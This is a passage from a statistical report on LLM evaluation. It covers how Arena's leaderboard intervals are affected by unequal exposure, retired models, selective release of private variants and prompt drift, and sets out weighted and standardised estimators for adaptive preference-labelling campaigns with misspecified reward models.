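The current sampling policy is simpler than the 2024 rule. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, describes sampling public models with typically equal probability, but showing new and leading ones more often. Fang and colleagues note that the usual analysis assumes the choice of pairs is independent of the items' strengths, and extra exposure for leading models breaks that assumption. The policy's claim that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however Arena sets the sampling probabilities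 is too strong. Reweighting can balance the pairs that have been compared, but it can't supply votes for two models that were never on the site together, or balance the prompts and voters.

Since November 2025 Arena has also published a "rank spread" for each model, which runs from the best to the worst rank consistent with all the models' intervals. It uses the overlap rule from 2024, but apparently without the correction for comparing many models. In the sample leaderboard from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source code, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a score of 1124.07, a variance of 10.85 and an interval from 1117.61 to 1130.53, which is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

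Requiring two intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing their difference, which partly makes up for the missing correction for multiple comparisons. For equally good models with independent errors and equal standard errors, the chance of wrongly separating at least one pair is about 5% with five models and about 38% with 20.

### Unequal exposure and retired models

The most detailed criticism of the platform is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025). They examined about two million votes on 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

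They found that the most frequently shown model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of battles, the platform's term for comparisons, on its busiest day, while the highest daily figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. The team collected only 5,800 battles over three months, about 65 a day on average, so the daily maximums are noisy and tend to be too high. The tenfold gap is still too large to be noise alone. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience.

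A model with a tenth of the votes gets an interval about three times as wide, as it should, so unequal exposure doesn't by itself make an interval too narrow. It becomes a problem when exposure changes along with the prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the operator's code listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

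To show how the two can interact, they simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles came mostly from the first task and the next 1,000 mostly from the second. Removing D after the first 1,000 battles changed the final ranking of all four models, because D's score reflected the old mix of tasks while the other models' scores reflected a newer one.

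In this report's terms, the target moved. Neither wider intervals nor reweighting pairs would correct for this, because every vote on D came from the first phase. The simulation shows that retiring models can reorder a leaderboard, but its win probabilities were chosen by hand to differ sharply between tasks, so it can't show how often this has happened on the real one.

### Choosing the best of several private variants

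The dispute that drew the most attention is about private testing. Arena lets companies test unreleased models under anonymous names and publishes a score only if the model becomes public. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. A company that releases its highest-scoring variant is likely to have picked one whose score was raised by chance.

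The table shows what happens to the best score and its published 95% interval if the variants are identical and their estimates have independent, normal errors.

| Identical variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Coverage of its interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 50 | 2.2 | 28% |

More votes per variant would reduce the excess in points, but they would shrink the interval in the same proportion, so the coverage would stay the same. Each interval is valid for a variant chosen in advance. The error comes from choosing a variant after seeing the results, which an ordinary sampling interval doesn't account for.

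The number of points this adds depends on how much the variants really differ. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but give inconsistent results, 100 points from ten variants in a summary and 50 points from 20 in the main text. The larger figure may be left over from an earlier version. On the platform's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so leads of 50 and 100 points mean win rates of 57% and 64%.

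In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operator objects that the simulation merely takes the maximum of normal draws with an arbitrary variance. The objection is reasonable, because a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, well above the standard errors of about 11 points in the team's own tests. Much of the simulated gain must therefore come from assumed differences in quality.

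Arena puts the gain from testing 50 variants at about 11 points with 3,000 votes. This is plausible if the variants are identical. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength, the standard error is 6.3 points, so the highest of 50 scores would exceed the true score by 14 points on average, or by 12 if a third of the votes were ties. A gain of 11 points is about two standard errors, which is enough to make the interval miss the true score most of the time.

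Arena also argues that private testing helps companies find their best models, as a good benchmark should. Private testing can do this and still inflate the winner's score. If 50 variants differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 10 points and each score has a standard error of 5, the winner's score is on average 25 points above the variants' mean, with about 20 points due to better quality and 5 to luck.

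Fresh votes fully remove the excess from selecting the best-scoring variant only if the analyst uses them alone. In its reply, Arena proposed that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the score would be marked provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. Suppose the best of 50 identical variants has 3,000 votes from private testing and gets 2,000 more after release. Pooling all 5,000 leaves about 60% of the original excess, or nearly 7 of Arena's 11 points. The resulting interval covers the true score only about 62% of the time, while an interval from the 2,000 fresh votes alone would have its usual coverage. The 2026 policy labels such scores "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive, but it doesn't specify whether the final score excludes the earlier ones.

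Willison (2025) records a different problem with the Llama 4 release. The operator said that the Llama 4 Maverick entry was a version customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. The interval could have been correct for that version but of little use for judging the one readers could download. Under the 2026 policy, a company that first offers a model to the public on Arena, ahead of the official release, must confirm in writing that the official release will be the same model. Ordinary anonymous testing carries no such requirement.

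Willison also criticised the operator's first reply to Singh and colleagues for not addressing cherry-picking. The reply stressed that the operator publishes scores only for publicly released models, but this rule hides the losing variants, so a reader can't tell how many attempts preceded a high score. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, identify another incentive for multiple entries. Under some conditions, producers can gain rank by submitting near-copies of a model, both in theory and in simulations calibrated to Arena's data.

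### Prompts, voters and style

A model's score averages over whatever visitors ask, and models differ in which topics they handle well. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with a language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on Python game programming but only 53.3% on film recommendations. If 20% of prompts were about Python games and 80% about film recommendations, GPT-4's overall lead would be 85 points on the Elo scale. With the same two models, a split of 40% and 60% would increase the lead to 153 points.

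Arena changed the mix of prompts behind its rankings in May 2026. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena had been converting 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons since March, and it now counts the votes from them. These prompts come mid-conversation and tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. The extra votes narrow the intervals, but the scores being estimated are now for a different mix of prompts.

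The new votes also favoured the model on the left and models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier turns of the conversation. Arena added a coefficient for each effect to the Bradley–Terry fit. These coefficients remove a bias that is the same size in every comparison, but not one that varies between organisations.

*Arena-Rank* uses the same kind of extension for its style-controlled leaderboards. If response length is one of the added features, the fit compares models as if their answers were equally long, so a model that wins mainly through long answers gets a lower score. The controlled and uncontrolled scores estimate different quantities, so this difference doesn't make either interval wrong. The uncontrolled score shows which model visitors prefer when the effect of length is included.

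The estimated gap between two models also depends on who votes. In 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, Arena visitors chose GPT-4 Turbo 81.2% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 254 points. Two graduate students who checked the facts before judging the same answers chose it 89.4% and 86.9% of the time, which corresponds to leads of 370 and 329 points. Chiang and colleagues take the high agreement between the groups as support for the quality of public votes. That agreement supports the order of these two models, but not the size of the gap.

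Voters can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies rising standards using data from Arena, where a changing public has judged many of the same fixed models for months. A higher standard that affects both answers equally would cancel out in the comparison and appear only as more "both are bad" votes. But the scores will change if voters start to care more about accuracy than style.

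### How few votes can decide a close rank

A statistically significant lead can still depend on a small share of the votes. In a direct comparison of two evenly matched models with N votes, a lead just reaches significance when the leader has 1.96√N more wins than losses. With 10,000 votes that margin is 196, so removing 196 of the leader's wins, about 2% of all votes, produces a tie. With a million votes, removing about 0.2% is enough. Inverse-frequency weights can further reduce the number of votes that must be removed, because one vote on a rare pair may count as much as a hundred on a common one.

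This doesn't mean the interval is too narrow, because a sampling interval isn't meant to cover the deliberate removal of one side's wins. Removing a random 2% would hardly change the lead. The calculation matters when something other than chance determines which votes count. In July 2025, LMArena's new filter for repeated prompts removed around 10% of all votes, and a filter for attempts to reveal a model's identity flagged less than 4%. Both rules are sensible, and neither targets a particular model, but they discard far more votes than a close rank depends on.

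Deliberate manipulation is harder to filter. Chiang and colleagues tested a method on 25 suspicious visitors and 25 normal ones, comparing each visitor's votes with past votes on the same pairs. They describe its true positive rate as 90%. But at the stricter of two settings, it flagged only 13 of the 25 suspicious visitors, a true positive rate of 52%. It flagged 14 visitors in total at that setting, so about 93% of its flags were correct.

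### Checking coverage without true scores

Nobody knows the models' true scores, so Chiang and colleagues checked the intervals' coverage on simulated votes. Over 20 trials, coverage centred on the nominal level regardless of the number of models. However, the votes came from the Bradley–Terry model, and without real visitors the simulation couldn't test for drift or for dependence between votes.

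They also computed intervals from parts of a set of 213,576 real votes and compared them with the scores from the whole set. The intervals with the chi-squared correction contained those scores every time. The authors consider this less meaningful than the simulation, and the full-data scores are estimates too. The close match between the bootstrap and closed-form intervals in 2025 doesn't test coverage any better, because a bootstrap that resamples single votes ignores any dependence between them, as the formula does.

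Submitting the same model twice makes it possible to check the intervals without knowing the model's true score. Singh and colleagues did this with Aya Vision 8B, and the two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They present the gap as evidence that multiple submissions bring an advantage, while Arena replied that the intervals overlap. The 17-point difference is about 1.1 times its standard error, so a gap of this size is expected if the intervals are correct.

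One pair of copies is weak evidence for or against the intervals having the right width. Among 100 such pairs, about five should differ by more than 1.96 standard errors if the width is right, and about 33 if the intervals are half as wide as they should be. Even that test would not detect a change in the quantity being estimated, because a change in the prompts or the voters would affect both copies alike.

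## From 2025: adaptive queries and a wrong model together

The sandwich interval allows for a wrong model if queries are drawn from a fixed distribution. Debiasing, batching and square-root weights handle adaptive queries, but they assume the model is correct. An analyst can't simply combine these methods, because what a wrong model estimates depends on the mix of queries, and in an adaptive campaign that mix depends on the labels. Two groups have addressed the combined problem. Guo and Xu posted a first version of their method in September 2025 and a more general one in June 2026. Leiner and colleagues used a different approach in a paper dated February 2026.

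### A target that depends on early labels

In the earlier example with facts, the true contrast is 1.5 whether two responses differ by one fact or by three, but the fitted model assumes a fixed reward per fact. Suppose a campaign collects 1,000 labels, half on each kind of pair, then gives 90% of the next 100,000 to the kind whose observed win rate is closer to 50%.

Both kinds of pair have a true win rate of 81.8%, so chance decides which one the campaign favours. The best-fitting coefficient for the later labels is 1.19 per fact if the campaign favours the one-fact pairs and 0.52 if it favours the three-fact pairs, with a standard error below 0.01 in both cases. Two teams could therefore follow the same protocol, make no calculation errors, and publish narrow intervals that are far apart.

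Each interval can be considered correct for the queries asked in its own campaign, but its target is then random. Nobody can state that target before the campaign ends, and a second campaign would not reproduce it.

Leiner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a curve. The outcome is 6a² plus noise, where a is a treatment dose between 0 and 1, and the analyst fits a straight line. The best line has a slope of 3 if the doses are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and 9.6 if they are spread evenly from 0.6 to 1. (The paper's caption gives 4 and 15, which appear to be miscalculations.) A model with the squared term would have the same best fit on both ranges.

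The remedy in both papers is to fix the target in advance. The analyst chooses an evaluation distribution e(q) over queries, and θ° becomes the parameter that fits best under that distribution:

Σ_q e(q)(π(q) − σ(θ°ᵀz))z = 0.

As before, π(q) is the true probability that the first response wins. In the example with facts, an even split between the two kinds of pair gives θ° = 0.64 in every repetition, no matter which queries the campaign included.

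Choosing e requires a judgement about how the reward model will be used. A developer might choose prompts in proportion to real traffic and draw two responses to each from a frozen version of the language model. Leiner and colleagues also allow the analyst to estimate the evaluation distribution from data, provided that in large samples the estimate doesn't depend on the campaign's history. Fixing e only ensures that all repetitions of the campaign have the same target, and doesn't make the model more accurate.

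The choice of evaluation distribution matters less for a model flexible enough to fit every query. If the analyst estimates a separate win rate for each of a campaign's ten pairs, the target for each pair is its win rate, under any evaluation distribution that includes that pair.

### Which weights keep the target

The campaign asks query q at step t with probability pₜ(q), given the history. Suppose the analyst multiplies each score by a weight w(q, Hₜ₋₁), which may depend on the query and the history but not on the label. Write m(q) = (π(q) − σ(θ°ᵀz))z for the mean score on query q at the target. Given the history, the weighted score has mean

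Σ_q pₜ(q) w(q, Hₜ₋₁) m(q).

If the model is correct, m(q) is zero for every query, so this sum is zero for any weights. Zhang and colleagues could therefore choose their square-root weights in 2021 purely to control the variance.

If the model is wrong, m(q) differs from zero on some queries, and the definition of θ° guarantees only that Σ_q e(q)m(q) = 0. Weighting each query by e(q)/pₜ(q) cancels the query probability and leaves this sum. Leiner and colleagues point out that this ratio is the only choice that works. Other weights might cancel one particular pattern of errors, but the analyst would have to know the pattern. The only change allowed is to multiply the ratio by a factor that is the same for every query at a given step, since that factor can move outside the sum.

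Square-root weights only partly correct for the campaign's mix of queries. They multiply pₜ(q) by √(e(q)/pₜ(q)), so the fit behaves as though the campaign had asked queries in proportion to √(e(q)pₜ(q)). If the evaluation distribution is an even split, a 90:10 campaign counts as a 75:25 one. The table shows what each method estimates in the example with facts.

| Later queries | No weights | Square-root weights | Exact ratio |
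|---|---|---|---|
| 90% one-fact pairs | 1.19 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| 90% three-fact pairs | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In the first case, an interval based on square-root weights settles around 0.87 and excludes 0.64 more firmly as labels accumulate.

Exact weights also let an analyst test the model by fitting it twice to the same labels, weighted each time to a different evaluation distribution. A correct model has the same parameter under both distributions, so a difference larger than sampling error is evidence of misspecification. The standard error of that difference must account for the shared labels. The test can detect only errors on queries that the campaign had some chance of asking.

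### When the weighted estimate is normal

Exact weights fix the target but not the amount of noise. Given the history, the weighted score has variance

Vₜ = Σ_q (e(q)²/pₜ(q)) E[ssᵀ | q],

where s is the unweighted score at θ°. This still contains the query probability. In the example with facts, Vₜ is 4.2 times as large when the campaign favours one-fact pairs as when it favours three-fact pairs, because the three-fact pairs have noisier scores and then also get the largest weights.

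Guo and Xu deal with this by requiring the inverse query probabilities to settle. They study a contextual bandit, in which each step begins with a context Xₜ and the algorithm then chooses one of a fixed number of actions. In a preference campaign, the context is the prompt and the action is the choice of which two responses to show. With three language models, for instance, there are three actions, one for each pairing. The target for action a is the vector θₐ that solves E[g(X, Y(a); θₐ)] = 0, where Y(a) is the label that action a would produce and g is a score function that the analyst chooses. The estimate solves

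Σₜ (1{Aₜ = a}/pₜ(a)) g(Xₜ, Yₜ; θ) = 0,

where the indicator 1{Aₜ = a} selects the steps at which the campaign chose a. With g(x, y; θ) = (y − σ(θᵀx))x, this is a weighted logistic regression that describes how the contrast between two language models varies with the prompt.

The stability condition is *scaled inverse-propensity convergence*. It requires a fixed sequence rₜ and a function ρ such that

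rₜ/pₜ(a) − ρ(a, Xₜ) → 0 on average.

If the probability of action a converges to a positive value, rₜ can be 1 and ρ is the inverse of that value. If the probability shrinks like 1/√t in every repetition, then rₜ = 1/√t and ρ = 1. In the 2025 version, Guo and Xu required the probabilities themselves to converge. The scaling added in 2026 also covers campaigns where some pairs are queried less and less often.

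Under this condition, the theorem gives

(T/√(Σₜ 1/rₜ)) (θ̂ₐ − θₐ) → N(0, J⁻¹ĪJ⁻ᵀ),

where T is the number of steps, J is the average derivative of g, and Ī is the average of ρggᵀ. It assumes a unique solution, a smooth g with a finite fourth moment, and contexts and potential labels that are independent from one step to the next. The minimum query probability may fall to zero, but more slowly than 1/t.

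When rₜ = 1, the standard error shrinks at the usual 1/√T rate. When rₜ = 1/√t, it shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many labels instead of four times as many. Over 10,000 steps, a campaign with rₜ = 1/√t chooses the rare action about 200 times, and the weighted estimate for that action is as precise as one from 150 ordinary labels.

A reward model shares one θ across all pairs, whereas the theorem gives each action its own parameters. The extension is short if every query probability stays above a positive floor. The weighted scores for the shared θ still have mean zero given the history, and Vₜ settles if every 1/pₜ(q) does, so the martingale central limit theorem applies as before. With Wₜ = e(qₜ)/pₜ(qₜ), the interval for a contrast is

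θ̂ᵀz ± 1.96 × √(zᵀĈ⁻¹ĴĈ⁻¹z),

where Ĉ = Σₜ Wₜp̂ₜ(1 − p̂ₜ)zₜzₜᵀ and Ĵ = Σₜ Wₜ²(Yₜ − p̂ₜ)²zₜzₜᵀ. This is the ordinary sandwich interval with weights added. The same construction works for the separate parameters in the theorem. Guo and Xu write that the analyst needs to know rₜ up to a constant factor, but in their formulas it cancels from the interval altogether.

With exact weights, the multiplier is 1.96 even when there are many features. Square-root weights need a much larger multiplier because they leave the curvature random. Under exact weights, the average curvature converges to its value under the evaluation distribution. Once the query probabilities settle, the noise is also stable, so a single contrast is approximately normal. This result still assumes that the number of features stays fixed as the number of labels grows.

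### How a wrong model can keep a campaign from settling

Guo and Xu show that a wrong model can keep a campaign from settling even when one action is clearly best. Their example uses LinUCB, a UCB rule that predicts each action's reward with a linear function of the context.

The context x is −4 or 1 with equal probability. In both contexts, the average reward is 1/2 for the first action and 1/12 for the second. But the working model for each action is θx, without an intercept, so it can't represent a constant reward. The best-fitting slope therefore depends on the contexts in which the algorithm chose the action. It is positive if the algorithm chose the action mostly at x = 1, and negative if mostly at x = −4.

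This creates a loop. At x = 1 the algorithm prefers the action with the larger slope, and at x = −4 it prefers the one with the smaller slope. If it mostly picks the first action at x = 1 and the second at x = −4, the slopes settle near 0.41 and −0.02, so it keeps making those choices. If it starts with the opposite choices, the slopes settle near −0.12 and 0.07, so it keeps making those instead. Early noise determines which pattern occurs. In both, the algorithm picks the worse action about half the time.

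Guo and Xu ran this 2,500 times for 10,000 steps each. They kept every action's probability at or above 1%, so no weight exceeded 100. The fitted slopes and the query probabilities each formed two clusters across the runs. The exactly weighted estimate stayed centred on its target, but its distribution was far from normal, although the distribution was normal when actions were chosen at random.

The reason is that, if label noise dominates, the weighted estimate of the second action's slope has about 14 times as much variance in one pattern as in the other. Its distribution over all runs is therefore a mixture of a narrow and a wide normal curve. Bounding the weights doesn't prevent this.

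However, a non-normal mixture doesn't by itself imply poor coverage, because each run computes its own standard error. Guo and Xu give no coverage figure for this example. If the first few hundred steps settle the pattern, later errors are nearly unrelated to it, and intervals from each run's own sandwich estimate could still cover the target about 95% of the time. The earlier coin-toss example worked for the same reason. Coverage is at greater risk when a campaign's choices keep responding to the same errors that end up in the estimate.

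### Query rules that settle despite a wrong model

The loop occurs only when the fitted model depends on the query mix and the rule's choice of queries changes sharply with the fitted model. Removing either condition can stabilise the campaign.

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to ignore the context. Guo and Xu prove that ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling satisfy it when they use only each action's average reward and the minimum probability of choosing each action declines at a controlled rate, such as t^(−α) with α between 0 and 1. The best action must be unique, so near ties remain a problem. In a preference campaign, this would mean choosing between a few language models by their overall win rates rather than by a reward model's prediction for each prompt.

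A second way is to make the rule smooth. Under softmax selection, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(score/γ), where a larger temperature γ makes the choice less sensitive to the score. Guo and Xu show that the query probabilities settle if the fitted scores converge, even to the wrong values, and the probabilities are a continuous function of the scores with a positive floor. Scores from ridge regression, a form of penalised least squares, converge if γ is large enough. Guo and Xu prove similar results for stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method that developers use to train neural networks, though mainly for linear scores.

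The proven threshold for the temperature γ is far too high to use. The formula gives about 43,000 for a case with two actions, one feature equal to 1 or −1, average rewards between −1 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a 5% floor. At that temperature, a one-point lead would raise a probability of 50% by only 0.0006 percentage points, so selection would be almost uniform. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the simulations used γ = 1 without apparent problems. The theory therefore supports smooth rules in general, but it doesn't establish whether a particular temperature is safe.

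A third way, which appears only in an appendix, is to choose queries with the exactly weighted estimate, and it may be the most useful for reward models. That estimate converges to the target for e whether or not the query probabilities settle, so the fitted model stops depending on the query mix, which breaks the loop. The query rule must still be continuous at the limit. If it always picks the highest-scoring option, exact ties must have probability zero. With a finite pool of pairs, two options tied at θ° would violate this, so a smooth rule would be safer.

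### Coverage when the query rule settles

Guo and Xu tested their intervals in five simulated environments, again with 2,500 runs of 10,000 steps. In two, the reward was a complicated function of the context. In the other three, the algorithm received only a noisy version of the true context. They collected the data with four rules: random choice, softmax with ridge regression, softmax with stochastic gradient descent, and an ε-greedy rule that ignores the context. The softmax rules had a minimum probability of 5%, while the ε-greedy rule's minimum declined roughly as 1/√t.

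For the best linear approximation to the reward, the nominal 95% intervals had coverage between 93% and 95% under random choice and both softmax rules in all five environments. Under the ε-greedy rule, coverage was somewhat too low in two environments and too high in another. In two environments, the variance of the estimates was also 10 to 100 times larger under this rule than under the others. A declining floor satisfies the theorem's conditions, but 10,000 steps were not always enough for the normal approximation to be accurate.

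A further test used data from HeartSteps, a 42-day trial of phone messages that encourage walking. Guo and Xu resampled the records of its 37 participants, simulated the outcomes, and measured how the effect of a message depends on how many the person has recently received. In 2,000 runs, coverage of the 95% intervals was 94.6% under random choice and under softmax with ridge regression, 94.7% under ε-greedy, and 95.1% under softmax with gradient descent. The three adaptive rules here gave each option a probability of at least 20%, which keeps the weights at 5 or below. The variance calculation also used the true contexts, which are known only in a simulation, so the results are stronger evidence for the theory than for how well the method would work on real data.

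All of these tests used query rules chosen because they should settle. The tests show that exact weights and a sandwich variance work with a wrong model under such rules, at moderate sample sizes and with few parameters. They do not measure how badly coverage suffers when a rule does not settle.

### Standardising each score instead

Leiner and colleagues allow query probabilities that never settle. They also use exact weights, then take advantage of the one freedom those weights leave. Before each step, they predict the variance Vₜ from the history and multiply the weighted score by V̂ₜ^(−1/2). This factor doesn't depend on which query the campaign goes on to ask, so the mean stays at zero. Each standardised score has a variance close to the identity matrix given the history, however the query probabilities move. The estimate solves

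Σₜ V̂ₜ^(−1/2) Wₜ(Yₜ − σ(θᵀzₜ))zₜ = 0.

The procedure has two stages because Vₜ depends on θ°. A first fit with exact weights gives a consistent estimate of θ°. The analyst uses this estimate to compute V̂ₜ for every step and then solves the equation above.

Standardising can also narrow the interval, because it gives less influence to the noisiest steps. Suppose Vₜ is 1 for half of a campaign and 4.6 for the other half. Exact weights alone give an average variance of 2.8. Standardising the scores reduces the corresponding figure to 1.9, which makes the interval about 18% narrower.

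The theorem states that

(1/√T) Σₜ V̂ₜ^(−1/2) ṡₜ (θ̂ − θ°) → N(0, Id),

where ṡₜ is the derivative of the weighted score and Id is the identity matrix. It yields a confidence region for the whole parameter vector. If the query probabilities never settle, the matrix in front of the error stays random. An interval for one contrast then has to come from projecting the region, with the same large multiplier as for square-root weights, but it keeps the right target when the model is wrong.

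### What the standardised method requires

The first requirement is a fixed positive lower bound on every query probability. Guo and Xu allow this bound to decrease, a case that Leiner and colleagues leave to future work.

The second is a consistent prediction of how each query's score behaves. For a preference label, this reduces to a consistent estimate π̂(q) of the choice probability, because the label is binary and its mean determines its variance. The required second moment is

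[π̂(q)(1 − π̂(q)) + (π̂(q) − σ(θ°ᵀz))²]zzᵀ.

An analyst with a consistent model of every choice probability already has a correct preference model, but Leiner and colleagues have in mind one who wants to report a simpler model that people can interpret. An error in π̂ leaves the weighted score centred on the target and affects only the standardisation, and thus the width and shape of the region. Consistency is still a demanding condition when each response pair appears once, because the flexible predictor has to generalise correctly to every pair in the evaluation distribution.

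The paper's recipe for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, uses the variance of the label where the theorem requires the second moment, so it leaves out the squared model error. The effect is small in the example with facts. If the campaign gives one-fact pairs a 10% chance and the evaluation distribution is an even split, a nominal 95% interval built this way has coverage of about 94%.

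Third, the analyst needs a separate sample of contexts to average over the prompts that might have arrived at step t. An unlabelled set of prompts from the same source is enough, and developers usually have one. Without it, they can randomly divide incoming prompts between two independent histories and use one to estimate the variance for the other. For a fixed pool of queries with known probabilities, the average is an exact sum and needs no extra prompts. In all three cases, developers have to store enough of the query rule at every step to compute pₜ(q) for queries they did not ask.

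The predictor can also reduce noise. Leiner and colleagues replace the weighted score with

Σ_q e(q)(f(q) − σ(θᵀz))z + Wₜ(Yₜ − f(qₜ))zₜ,

where f(q) is a prediction of the choice probability that uses only past data. The first part treats the predictions as labels for all queries, and the second corrects them using the one label that arrived. The mean is right even if the predictions are poor. In a labelling campaign, f might come from a language model acting as a judge.

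The gain is limited because no prediction removes the randomness of a person's choice. In the example with facts, even perfect predictions would cut the variance of the weighted term by only about 15% for one-fact pairs and 2% for three-fact pairs.

### Coverage when the query rule does not settle

For their experiments, Leiner and colleagues took patient records from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a ten-year study of knee disease, and simulated the effects of eight hypothetical treatments. Several algorithms, including ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling, assigned the treatments. The target coverage was 90%. The paper plots the achieved coverage but does not tabulate it.

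Unweighted intervals reached 90% coverage under uniform assignment but not under any adaptive rule. Exact weights with an ordinary sandwich variance, and square-root weights, needed many more observations to reach 90% and did not reach it under Thompson sampling. The standardised method reached 90% whether it used outside data or sample splitting, although splitting made the intervals notably wider. A version that reused the same patients for both purposes did about as well as the one with outside data, but no proof supports it.

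These headline results come from a scenario in which the fitted model was correct and two treatments tied for best, so they test instability more than misspecification. In two further scenarios, treatment effects depended on patient characteristics that the fitted model left out, and the results were broadly similar. The paper attributes the poor coverage of both weighting methods in those two scenarios to their reliance on a correct model. That explains the poor coverage of the square-root weights, but exact weights do not require a correct model. They more likely failed because assignment probabilities did not settle or came too close to zero.

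### The cost of weighting in a preference campaign

Suppose a prompt has three response pairs and the evaluation distribution gives each a third of the weight. The campaign asks about the first pair with probability 0.90 and about the others with probability 0.05 each. If the scores for all three are equally variable, the variance relative to uniform querying is

(1/3)²/0.90 + (1/3)²/0.05 + (1/3)²/0.05 = 4.6.

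The standard error is 2.1 times as large, so 10,000 labels give the same precision as about 2,200 uniform ones. The table shows the loss of precision for other allocations.

| Query probabilities | Variance relative to uniform | Uniform labels equivalent to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.3 | 7,700 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 2.4 | 4,200 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 4.6 | 2,200 |
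| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 22 | 450 |

An uneven allocation can help if some scores are noisier than others. The best query probabilities are proportional to e(q) times the standard deviation of the score. But the 0.90 allocation would be best only if the standard deviation of scores for the first pair were 18 times that of the others. Active selection needs fewer labels when the model is correct because a label on one pair provides evidence about all the rest. The analyst can't fully trust that evidence when the model is wrong, so pairs that matter for the target need their own labels.

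Drawing a fixed share of queries from the evaluation distribution e limits how much the weights can increase the variance. If that share is 20%, pₜ(q) is never below 0.2e(q), no weight exceeds 5, and the variance is at most five times what it would be if all queries came from e. These bounds hold for any pool size and any adaptive rule for the other 80%. The fixed share does not make the query probabilities settle, so the analyst still needs a stable rule or standardised scores.

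Both theorems assume, like the 2021 theory for square-root weights, that prompts and potential labels come from the same distribution at every step, independently of the past. This rules out conversations that build on the chosen reply, labeling standards that drift over time, and repeated labels from one annotator.

### Pairs that a deterministic rule excludes

Neither exact weights nor square-root weights work with deterministic query rules, because e(q)/pₜ(q) is undefined for every pair with probability 0. Recording a probability of 1 for each chosen query doesn't help. The weight is then e(qₜ), and given the history, the weighted score has mean e(qₜ)m(qₜ), which isn't zero when the model is wrong on that query.

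If the query rule never selects some pair, no method can recover that pair's contribution to the target from the labels alone. In the earlier cycle, a campaign that compares only A with B and B with C produces the same data whether annotators prefer A to C or C to A. The best-fitting parameter under an evaluation distribution that includes comparisons of A with C differs between those two populations, so an interval narrow enough to distinguish the two values cannot cover the parameter in both populations. Inference about the target therefore requires an assumption about the missing pair, such as a correct model or a bound on the model's error.

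A deterministic rule that keeps returning to every pair is less harmful. With a small pool, the analyst can estimate each pair's win rate from its own labels and fit the reward model to those rates, giving each pair the weight e(q). This works if every pair gets many labels and its share of all labels converges, as it should under the rule that always queries the pair with the largest standard error. It fails when the pool has more pairs than the campaign has labels, so such a campaign has to randomise its choices.

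## By 2026: guarantees for a campaign with repeated annotators

Guo and Xu allow both adaptive queries and a wrong model, as do Leiner and colleagues, but their theorems require potential labels that are independent from one step to the next. Returning annotators break this assumption because their tastes are stable and their fatigue grows. Clustering by annotator accounts for this dependence only if no annotator's labels help determine another's queries. The closest result for a campaign with all these features comes from research on health apps.

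### Independent people, dependent labels

Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022), in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data*, study trials in which an app repeatedly chooses a treatment, such as a prompt to exercise, for each user. After each round, the algorithm pools everyone's data to update its rule. The results hold for a fixed number of rounds T as the number of users n grows. They assume that what each user would do under every possible sequence of treatments is an independent draw from one population. A single user's outcomes may be correlated, drift over time and depend on earlier treatments.

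In a labelling campaign, the users are annotators and the treatments are queries. Let Sᵢ(θ) be the sum of annotator i's scores over all rounds. The estimate θ̂ solves the unweighted equation Σᵢ Sᵢ(θ̂) = 0, and the fitted model may be wrong. Let b̂ be the settings of the query rule, such as the coefficients of the current reward model. As n grows, b̂ must converge to a fixed value b°. The target θ° is the best-fitting parameter when the rule uses b° instead of b̂.

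To first order, the error in θ̂ is proportional to

(1/n) Σᵢ Sᵢ(θ°) + V(b̂ − b°),

where the first term behaves as if the annotators were independent and the matrix V measures how the average score at θ° responds to a small change in the settings. The clustered sandwich accounts only for the first term. The second term arises because a chance error in b̂ shifts the next round's queries for everyone at once, and a wrong model fits a different θ to a different mix of queries.

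The settings also come from the annotators' labels, so b̂ − b° is approximately an average of individual contributions gᵢ. The *adaptive sandwich variance* therefore replaces Sᵢ with Sᵢ + Vgᵢ in the estimate of J and keeps the rest of the sandwich formula.

The effect can be large even if nobody's labels are correlated. Take the earlier example with facts, where the true contrast is 1.5 whether two responses differ by one fact or three. Each annotator answers one query in each of two rounds. The first round splits the queries evenly. In the second, each query is a one-fact pair with probability σ(−ad̂), kept between 5% and 95%. Here d̂ is the first-round log-odds for one-fact pairs minus that for three-fact pairs, so the rule favours whichever kind looked closer to even, and a controls how strongly. Per annotator, the variance of the score sum is

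1.54 + 0.33a + 0.18a²,

but the clustered sandwich estimates only the 1.54. In large samples, a nominal 95% interval then covers the target about 91% of the time with a = 1 and 62% with a = 5. Recruiting more annotators doesn't help, because all three terms shrink at the same rate.

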